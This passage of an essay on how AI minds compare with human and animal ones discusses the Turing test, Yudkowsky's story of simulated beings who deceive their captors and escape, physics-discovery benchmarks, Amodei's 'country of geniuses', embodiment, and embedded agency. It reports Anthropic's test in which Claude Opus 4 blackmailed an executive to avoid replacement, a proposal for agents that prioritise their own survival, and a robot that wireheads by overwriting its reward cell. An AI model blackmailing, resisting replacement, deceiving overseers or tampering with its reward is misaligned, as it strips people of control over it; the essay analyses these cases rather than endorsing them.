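His account fits the flattery in GPT-4o, but pressures alone don't determine what a system will do. Karpathy lists self-preservation as a pressure only on animals. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, an AI agent learned from a company's emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few milder options, so this isn't an estimate of everyday behaviour. Still, Claude has no ancestors that survived by avoiding replacement. It had been trained on many stories about people who would do the same, and it displayed a familiar human motive.

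### Human concepts and inhuman errors

In conversation, language models can be hard to tell from people. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A shoggoth with a good mask would also pass this test, so we learn little from it about how the model works.

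Other research gets somewhat closer to how AI models work. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave models sets of three objects from a collection of 1,854 and asked which was the odd one out. They calculated 66 dimensions from 4.7 million answers that explained the models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions behind people's choices. However, the models had learned about these objects from people's descriptions and pictures.

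Models also resemble each other in how they arrange meanings. Many of them represent a sentence as a long list of numbers. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a translator that converts one model's lists into another's without seeing the same sentence in both forms. On a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, its translations scored up to 0.92 when compared with the second model's own lists. That would be impossible if each model arranged meanings in its own arbitrary way. Similar training text could explain much of the similarity.

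But a model with human concepts may use them in ways that people don't. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had learned this explanation from human writing, but the method it actually used had developed in training. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking, though rarely about written arithmetic.

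Some errors are stranger. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) found that adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a maths problem more than doubled a reasoning model's chance of getting it wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the same original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A person could not pick up a friend's love of owls from a list of numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same original.

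*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that we should not call language models "alien intelligence" until somebody defines the term precisely. These studies support that advice, because language models can sort objects much as people do but also add numbers in a way nobody teaches.

### A message from slower minds

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humans are the aliens. The average IQ on Earth is 140, and one person in a thousand is as talented as Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the sequence as a string of bits.

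The bits come in groups of 32, and after 512 groups the pattern starts to repeat approximately. This suggests a grid, like a picture with rows 512 cells wide. The stars stop after 256 rows, so the whole message contains

$$32 \times 512 \times 256 = 4{,}194{,}304\ \text{bits}$$

and takes about a month and a half to arrive. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a space with five dimensions, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes by fixed local rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, scientists show talented students only the first 32 rows and test how well they predict the other 224.

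Ten years later, a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits rule out the known automaton theories and fit small movements in the five-dimensional space. A third grid reveals how the objects accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect. To the senders, the grids are frames of a video, and from just a few of them humanity has worked out much of the physics of another universe.

Over the following millennia, people see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the creatures are not very bright and that our universe is a simulation running on the creatures' computer. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the creatures' internet, read their physics papers, and persuade someone to mix the contents of some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better ones. All this takes half a billion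 years for humanity and three days for the creatures, who never suspect anything.

The story makes it easy to imagine being on the AI's side of the screen. Its conclusion depends on the humans thinking enormously fast, cooperating for half a billion years, and having captors who can't or don't inspect their thoughts. If the creatures' days are as long as ours, the humans think about 60 billion times faster. Amodei speaks of AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than people. At 300 times human speed, three days would amount to about two and a half years of thought. That is still a large advantage, but it doesn't allow a civilisation's lifetime to plan each sentence.

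### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky also draws a moral about how much a mind could learn from little evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame. He accepts that there are limits to what can be learned from evidence, but thinks they are far above anything people achieve. One bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

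titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as the blogger who played Stockfish at queen odds, thinks the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. The trouble is less the number of bits than what they are about. Newton's law says that masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ attract each other with force

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a very small constant. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, $F$ is about 3 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A webcam would show both apples falling side by side with no sign that they attract each other, and the simplest conclusion would be that they don't. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction in the eighteenth century with heavy lead balls and a delicate balance, shielded from the air. Nobody could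 do that experiment by accident.

Choosing between Newton and Einstein is harder still. At the Earth's surface, their theories differ by around one part in a billion. Over a fall of five centimetres that is less than the width of an atom, so both theories predict identical frames:

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein} \mid \text{frames})}{P(\text{Newton} \mid \text{frames})} \approx 1 \times \frac{P(\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{Newton})}$$

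The frames don't change the relative odds of Newtonian gravity and general relativity, and a preference for simple theories favours Newton. titotal lists other explanations that fit equally well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. That example also supports Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein began from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed box. A brilliant observer might therefore think of general relativity early on, but would have no reason to believe it.

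A reader replied to titotal that the laws of physics would probably fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes. But a program that predicts the images also has to describe the camera, the apple and the lighting, and each new frame mostly repeats the last. Finding the program is another obstacle. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which allows

$$2^{8000} \approx 10^{2408}$$

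different programs, whereas Cotra's estimate for all the computation in the history of nervous systems was $10^{41}$ operations. No computer will search through them all. Physicists didn't either, so a clever learner may find shortcuts, but the theoretical limit Yudkowsky refers to assumes unlimited computing power.

titotal had also played a trick on his readers. The apple and the grass in his essay were computer graphics, and neither program contained Newton's or Einstein's gravity.

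### Language models in worlds with different physics

Researchers have put AI systems in a position rather like that of Yudkowsky's humans. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of simulated planets. The model predicted the orbits accurately, but the force law implied by its predictions was nonsense.

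Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started without any information about which bins were close together. It also received a long history of positions, which let it extend an ellipse, as Kepler did, without representing force. Liu and colleagues gave a network continuous coordinates, added noise in training to make it more stable, and limited its input to the most recent positions. With these assumptions built in, the network developed internal representations of Newton's forces, which Vafa's network had not done with 20 billion tokens of data. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's laws when they chose the assumptions.

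Language models that can run experiments do better. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, such as forces that reverse over time or invisible particles. The models were warned in the prompt that physics might differ from ours. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and half of them at least once in five attempts. Models failed mainly because they experimented too little. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but it tended to settle on a law early and adjust the numbers instead of reconsidering the law. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, found that models' ability at such tasks had risen steeply within six months but varied a lot between subjects.

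*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by telling models nothing about the physics. Twelve models were put in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told to explore. A discovery counted only if the model stated the altered law correctly and its experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other eleven models never succeeded. In one room, a force pushed a red ball north but paused whenever somebody pushed or threw an object. Astra noticed the ball restart, dropped its planned experiment and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

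A hint raised Astra's success rate to 28.6%, and taking away its ability to build apparatus lowered it to 4.8%. Allowing five times as many turns didn't improve it, because Astra usually stopped after about 40 turns. There were few runs, but the apparatus result supports titotal's point about experiments, and the turns result shows that more time to think doesn't help a system that fails to identify what remains unexplained.

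Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap from experience to new basic principles that Einstein made. Astra's discoveries suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for small laws in small rooms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing for a leap as large as Einstein's by training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report, describes an early attempt with a model trained on text from before 1900. Given facts about light striking metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but most of the time it only imitated the physics writing of the period.

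Real AI systems have a big advantage over the humans in the story because their training data already includes physics papers. It also includes a vast amount of writing about human psychology, whereas Yudkowsky's humans had to guess the aliens' psychology from pictures. Limits on what can be inferred from a few frames therefore offer little protection against a model trained on the results of centuries of experiments.

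### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared powerful AI to a foreign country rather than an alien. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei (2026) asked the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, had suddenly appeared somewhere in the world, and to assess them as a national security adviser would. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei thinks this country might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

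The comparison corrects a real weakness in the picture of AI as one clever machine. A company that has trained a model can run many copies of it, and the copies can share their work. However, speed of thought helps only with the part of a job that consists of thinking. If that part is a fraction $p$ of the work and the AI does it $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

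Suppose a ten-year drug project involves eight years of analysis and two years of waiting for patients to respond. If the analysis goes 100 times faster ($s = 100$), the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even infinitely fast geniuses could not raise that factor above 5. They could run many trials at once, but the patients would not respond any sooner. Amodei took such delays into account in 2024, when he predicted that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

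The people in a country of 50 million differ from one another. If each independently had a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority vote would almost certainly be right. Identical copies of an AI that all make the same mistakes would be right only 60% of the time, however many voted. Their similarity might make them easier to coordinate, but they would all share any flaw in their motives.

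Copies of today's models work for millions of different customers, often for direct competitors, and sharing weights doesn't give them the common interest that the word "country" suggests. Amodei concedes that "the analogy is not perfect" because the geniuses' motives could be anything from obedient to alien. The comparison therefore doesn't settle what the geniuses want, the question that matters most to a security adviser. Amodei's interview with Patel also covers why China and America can't both have a country of geniuses. In that discussion, a government possesses the geniuses, and the danger comes from whoever commands them.

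Critics have mostly objected to what the comparison leaves out. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary named after the essay, reviews the properties the geniuses are supposed to have. It accepts that AI is already faster than people in some fields and is making good progress with digital tools, but counts broad superiority, long independent work and coordination between copies as significant obstacles. It also points out that Amodei doesn't mention robust generalisation or world models, which most models lacked in the room with the red ball. Hagens, in *A Country of Geniuses*, finds the metaphor useful but wants more attention to the incentives, constraints and fragilities of the world the geniuses would enter. Unlike a real country with its own farms and power stations, a datacenter depends on other people for electricity, spare parts and any experiment that requires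 physical work.

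## Whether general intelligence needs a body

The AI systems in Amodei's metaphor of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" have no bodies. Some researchers think that such systems can never be generally intelligent, because intelligence requires embodiment. They use "embodiment" to mean at least three different things.

People who say general intelligence needs a body may mean any of three things. The most literal is a physical body, which takes up space, moves and can break. The second is a loop of acting and sensing, in which a system acts, observes the effect and chooses its next action accordingly. A simulated body can provide this loop. The third is having something at stake, as an animal does because it can starve.

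| | Physical body | Loop of acting and sensing | Something at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | Barely: it makes a move and receives the reply | No |
| Minecraft agent such as Dreamer | No | Yes, through a simulated body | Only points, which stop when its character dies |
| Chatbot | No | Only in conversation, unless it has tools | No |
| Robot | Yes | Yes | Usually not: it can break, but its program may attach no importance to that |
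| Squirrel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(A chatbot runs on physical hardware, but its owners can move it to another computer without changing what it can do.)

Animals have all three kinds of embodiment, so we can't learn from a comparison with animals which one intelligence depends on, but we sometimes can from experiments. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, argue for embodied AI and cite a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who put kittens on a carousel in pairs. One kitten controlled the movement while the other rode along, so both saw the same things. Only the active kitten's vision developed normally. Both kittens had bodies and could have been hurt, but only the active one had the loop between moving and seeing, so the study is evidence that the second kind of embodiment matters, at least for kittens' vision.

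### Insects first

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the best-known case for starting with bodies. In the 1980s many AI programs still relied, as SHRDLU had, on a tidy description of the world that a programmer had supplied. Brooks built robots that had no such description. His six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground using many small programs, each linking a few sensors to a few motors. One program lifted a leg, another swung a raised leg forward, and none contained a map. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need a stored copy that may be out of date.

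Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" also argues from the timing of evolution that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago, and humans in something like their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is about 5,000 years old. More than 99.9% of evolution's time had passed before there were people. Brooks concluded that researchers should build artificial insects first.

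The timing of an ability's evolution is weak evidence of its difficulty, since evolution was not directed toward reasoning. Language models are also a counterexample to the order Brooks recommended, because they learned to write and reason without first learning to walk. He could reply that they learned these abilities from text written by people who can walk.

Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained that evolution had improved the senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent. We find seeing and walking easy because our biological machinery for them is so good. People call this Moravec's paradox, and often shorten it to the rule that what is easy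 for people is hard for machines.

Moravec's paradox is about which abilities are hard to build into machines. It doesn't imply that a system without those abilities can't be intelligent. If anything, it implies that machines will master desk work before housework.

### Embodiment as a condition

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) go further and make embodiment a requirement. They note that there is no agreed test for general intelligence, so a system will count as generally intelligent when enough experts accept that it is. Passing exams hasn't convinced experts, and answering common-sense questions in text would convince only some. Tan and Jaiswal think most researchers won't be convinced until an AI system has operated a robot in ordinary, uncontrolled surroundings for a long time.

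They may be right about what would persuade people, but a system can have an ability without demonstrating it persuasively. Their definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, so a Minecraft agent would meet it but never satisfy their sceptics.

They also argue that language leaves too much out. If a system is asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, its answer can ultimately be justified only by the fact that people have eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm, so the explanation is "rooted in embodiment". That is true, but somebody who has never eaten a banana can still rely on other people's experience, and text is one of the main ways of passing it on.

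Some tasks plainly do need a body, or at least control of one. If general intelligence has to include plumbing, then a chatbot without hands fails by definition. But Stephen Hawking couldn't have mended a tap for most of his adult life, and nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence. (He had once had full use of his body, so his case doesn't show that a mind can develop without one.)

Paolo and colleagues set a much lower bar for embodiment, counting an intelligent network router as embodied because it senses traffic, acts on it and adapts. But they put much more emphasis on what an agent cares about. They argue that large language models make things up because they don't care about the truth, and propose building agents that "prioritize their continued existence" and their ties to people. They expect such agents to learn to value truth because they would need it.

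But deception also helps animals survive, as camouflage shows. An agent that puts its own existence first has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Paolo and colleagues expect alignment to become more natural, since people already know how to guide children and pets, but they accept that such agents would still need oversight. An AI can also act to preserve itself without having a real stake in its survival. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced, although it had no body and no hunger.

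### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

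The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

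Bender and Koller call the observable side of language its form. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. These intents usually concern something outside language. The octopus observes only forms, so it can't learn the relation, however long it listens. The same would be true of any language model that learned only to predict text.

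If meaning is a link to things outside language, it follows almost at once that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts this conclusion under that definition but notes that the field also uses definitions under which it doesn't follow. The octopus story also combines two separable abilities, picking out a coconut from a row of objects and giving useful advice. A system with only text can't pick out the coconut because it has no way to receive the objects. For giving advice, however, the octopus is a poor comparison for language models. It has overheard only two people, whereas models are trained on accounts by people who met bears, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

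Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes the octopus can only memorise. GPT-3 learned from text alone and was good at three-digit subtraction, yet when OpenAI checked 2,000 such problems, it found only two in the training data. GPT-3 had evidently learned some kind of procedure.

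The best general reply to the view that intelligence needs a body is *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025). Language is a compressed description of the world that many people have worked on. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children who grow up with them learn them easily. A network that gets good at predicting text therefore has to learn much of what the writers knew, including how things look and what causes what. People born blind know a surprising amount about colour, probably in part from language.

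To test how much text leaves out, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, asked two early chatbots to rate 4,442 words that people had already rated, for example on how pleasant the thing is or how much it involves the legs. They compared the chatbots' ratings with people's using a rank correlation, in which 1 means that the model and the people put the words in exactly the same order.

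| Ratings (median correlation with people) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and ease of picturing | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Text carried less information about the senses than about feelings, as the critics would expect. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings closely tied to vision. The correlation with human ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine rose from 0.26 to 0.91. The two models differed in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. But if training on images helped, then GPT-3.5 lacked pictures, which a system can have without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance on them, so more text can close part of the gap.

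It may also take very little to connect words to things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the numerical codes that language models use for words can be mapped onto those of vision models accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. The text-trained system is then like someone who has an accurate map but doesn't know where they are on it, and a few landmarks would help them a lot.

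### What context adds

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, have turned the octopus argument into a theorem. Let $M$ be what the speaker means, $U$ the words and $C$ the context. Then

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left side measures, in bits, how uncertain a listener is about the meaning when they have only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also shares the context, and the second is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words.

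In their example from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" If he is equally likely to mean "bring me one" or "look out, one is falling", someone who reads only the word has one bit of uncertainty, while a workmate on the site has none. The equation is therefore 1 = 0 + 1, where the reader's uncertainty equals the workmate's plus the information available on the site. No amount of training would let a reader with only the word guess right more than half the time.

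The theorem correctly establishes that a single utterance often doesn't contain enough information, but this limits people as much as AI systems. A person who reads "Slab!" in a transcript gets no help from having a body, because they aren't on the building site. A camera there would help either the person or an AI system. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot usually has that. The theorem is therefore a good reason to connect a system to its surroundings, but a poor reason to think it can't be intelligent without that connection.

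### Shadows in Plato's cave

In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things outside and take them for reality. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, applied the allegory to AI in "Language Models in Plato's Cave", a June 2025 essay on his site, *Learning and Control*. In his version, the shadows are the text that people leave on the internet.

Levine asks why models that learn to predict video have so far gained nothing like the abilities of models that learn to predict text, even though video shows the physical world directly. In passages that the reader latentnumber (2025) posted in an online discussion of the essay, Levine suggests that language models may be "observing the human mind and copying its function", a roundabout kind of brain scan. On this explanation, people had already made sense of the world, and the models copied some of the results without acquiring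 the method that produced them. He offers this as an alternative to the inference that the mind may learn in much the same way as language models, because they gain some of its abilities through a simple learning method.

Levine's argument is more careful than the octopus argument. He can accept that language models know a great deal and still doubt that they could have discovered it themselves. His argument also explains why text was such a shortcut, a point Lupyan and colleagues would readily accept. *The cave allegory revisited*, on the Alignment Forum, uses a similar picture with a more hopeful emphasis. It describes GPT as a blind oracle in a deeper cave who can't see even the shadows but still learns a lot by listening to the prisoners talk.

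The best reply to Levine is that a model can learn to reason by copying humans and then go beyond them. It can apply human ways of reasoning to problems that no human has solved, and further training by reward can improve that reasoning. This reply is strongest for tasks where everything relevant can be written down. A robot learning to pick up an egg needs practice or a demonstration, because nobody has written down exactly how hard to squeeze.

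### Theorems without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the claim that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense. He asks us to imagine a system with no senses that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems possible. There is plenty of evidence that some thought, such as thinking about red, depends on the body, but far less that all thought does.

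Chalmers gave the address in January 2023. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him towards the end, so a person with a body contributed. But Claude, which did much of the work, has no body and had nothing to lose by failing.

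These proofs are strong evidence that mathematical research at the highest level needs neither a physical body nor a stake in survival, but they don't show that it can do without a loop of acting and sensing. Both results exist in a form that a computer can check line by line, and a system that can submit a step, see it rejected and try another is acting and sensing in a very narrow world. Defenders of embodiment can also point out that the models learned mathematics from people, although human mathematicians did too.

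### Humanity's First Exam

Skill at mathematics is weak evidence of the abilities that Moravec thought were hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests those abilities with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people answered 90.8% correctly on the 136 original questions, from which the researchers made the rest, and typically took about a minute for each.

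Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second one put the share for perception at 72%. The figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because 58% of the questions include a picture. Per question, those with pictures produced at least

$$\frac{0.73/0.58}{0.27/0.42} \approx 2$$

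times as many wrong answers as those without.

The better evidence for Moravec's paradox comes from comparing which tasks are hard for people and which are hard for models. On the initial 315 questions, people did worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the questions that survived later checks, models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, which understates the models' overall accuracy. This might also distort the ranking of categories, because suitable questions are hard to find where models rarely fail.

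None of this shows that a model needs a body to see well. The exam has a stricter score, the share of question groups in which a model gets all four versions right on all four tries. On vision, two models without bodies scored 73.9% (GPT-6 Astra) and 90.2% (GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later) by this measure.

The exam is more relevant to the loop. Models received each picture once and had no tools, so they couldn't zoom in or cut out a part. Keys bunched on a ring are a typical source of error, and a person counting real keys would spread them out. Thinking for longer is no substitute for such actions. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics but by only 3.1 on vision.

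### Robots that started from text

Robots have a body and a feedback loop between sensing and acting, but their results are much less impressive than the theorems. Stanford researchers organised the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which simulated robots had to do 50 household jobs, such as picking up rubbish. Entrants could learn from about 200 demonstrations of each job. The winning program earned 26% of the available credit. In the same year, a Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest.

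Physical robots have done better on jobs they have practised. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, which Levine co-founded, reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots had learned from their own attempts as well as from people's demonstrations and corrections. On some of the hardest jobs, this training more than doubled the amount of work they completed and roughly halved their failures. The company chose the jobs itself. Today's robots are probably better than either of these results suggests.

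The loop therefore matters a great deal for physical skill, as Brooks and Levine would expect. But Physical Intelligence reversed the order of learning that Brooks recommended. It started with a model trained on text and pictures from the web, then taught it to move. Google DeepMind had shown in 2023 why this helps. When its RT-2 robot was told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although its movement training had not covered extinction.

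Having a body has not made these robots better at anything else. They get much of their planning ability and common sense from the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. If a body were the missing ingredient of general intelligence, one might expect the robots to plan better or have more common sense than chatbots.

### What games, ghosts and animals suggest about bodies

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, an IBM employee read the program's moves from a screen and moved the pieces by hand. This work doesn't affect the result of a chess game, but in a kitchen, seeing and handling objects would be most of the job. Comparisons with games make perception and movement look like details because a program playing a game receives a perfect description of the position and its moves are carried out exactly. Even the ARC-AGI-3 games reach the player as a grid of numbered colours.

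Karpathy's metaphor of language models as ghosts has the opposite fault of suggesting that they have no connection with bodies. The models learn from documents written by people who had burned their fingers and carried shopping, which is why a chatbot can give good advice on both. A company can also put a language model into a robot, whereas a ghost can't acquire a body.

Intelligence in general does not require hunger, fear or a struggle to survive, and a mind does not have to learn to move before it can learn to reason. The systems that proved the year's theorems did without all of these. They seem essential in comparisons with animals because they are part of how animals became intelligent, and until recently animals were the only intelligent things we knew of. The feature of animal intelligence most likely to matter for machines is the squirrel's loop of acting and sensing. A chatbot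 gets such a loop as soon as a developer connects it to a browser or a robot arm, and it is then unclear whether the arm is part of the AI system or part of the world it acts on.

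## Where an AI system ends and its surroundings begin

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents to explain why it is hard to say where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy is "playing" real life. She is made of the same materials as everything around her, so she can be damaged, copied or predicted, and she can alter herself.

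Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei a dualistic agent and Emmy an embedded one. A chess program is in Alexei's position, whereas a coding agent that can change files on the computer it runs on is closer to Emmy.

### A loop made for Alexei

Theories of reinforcement learning usually describe an agent and its environment as taking turns. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_t$ is the list of everything that has passed between them so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after a given history, and the environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each response. The probability of a history of $m$ steps is then

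$$P(h_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\;\mu(o_t, r_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Hutter's AIXI both use this loop. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

The formula assumes Alexei's position. The environment depends on the agent only through $a_t$, so two agents that take the same actions get the same responses, whatever they were thinking. Nothing in the environment can read an agent's program and react to what it is about to do, or change $\pi$. The formula also assumes that thinking takes no time.

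### What goes wrong for Emmy

If Alexei can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, he compares the outcomes and takes the ten. Emmy may know her own program well enough to predict her choice, and then she has to work out what would happen if she did something she knows she won't do. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that gets this wrong. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get \$5, and if I take the ten I get nothing".

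1. If there were a proof of $P$, the program would find it and take the five.
2. It would then get \$5, so the first half of $P$ would be true. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false.
3. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the program can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true can also prove $P$.

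Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five. People don't have this trouble, and nobody expects a chatbot to make this mistake, but the example shows that we lack a good theory of choice for agents that can predict themselves. One obvious remedy, having the agent act at random now and then to learn what its other options lead to, can teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose a security guard's employer can read the guard's mind. A single random theft might go unpunished, so the guard could wrongly conclude that stealing is safe, when a settled habit of it would get the guard fired.

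Emmy also has to understand a world that is larger than she is. If her memory holds $n$ bits, it can be in $2^n$ states. The world includes her memory, so even if everything else in it came to a single bit, the world could be in $2^{n+1}$ states, twice as many as her memory can represent. She therefore has to simplify. Her model can also change the thing it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else.

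The third problem arises when Emmy builds a more capable successor to pursue her goals. She can't work out all its plans in advance, since she would hardly need it if she could. For the successor, helping Emmy may be like helping a toddler who is confused about the world and seems to want almost anything if asked in the right way. Emmy faces the same problem whenever she improves herself, because her future self is also a successor.

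Finally, Emmy is made of parts that may work against each other. An agent that builds houses might create a second agent to design the stairs. If the second agent cares only about stairs, it may recommend a staircase so large that it leaves no room for a kitchen. Training can also produce such an agent by accident, which is the worry about mesa-optimizers.

### A reward in a memory cell

The formal loop leaves out where the reward is stored, but a real robot has to store it somewhere. Suppose a robot collects litter, a sensor counts the pieces that go into its bin, and a program writes the hourly count into a memory cell. The robot reads its reward from that cell and also has permission to write to it.

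| Plan for the next hour | Reward in the designers' loop | Reward in the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ten pieces of litter | 10 | 10 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Write 1,000 into the cell | no such action | 1,000 |

The designers of a litter-collecting robot assumed that its reward is the number of pieces it collects. In the physical robot, the reward is whatever number is stored in a memory cell, and collecting litter is only one way to change that number. A robot that plans for the largest reward will write to the cell directly and leave the litter on the ground. Researchers call this wireheading.

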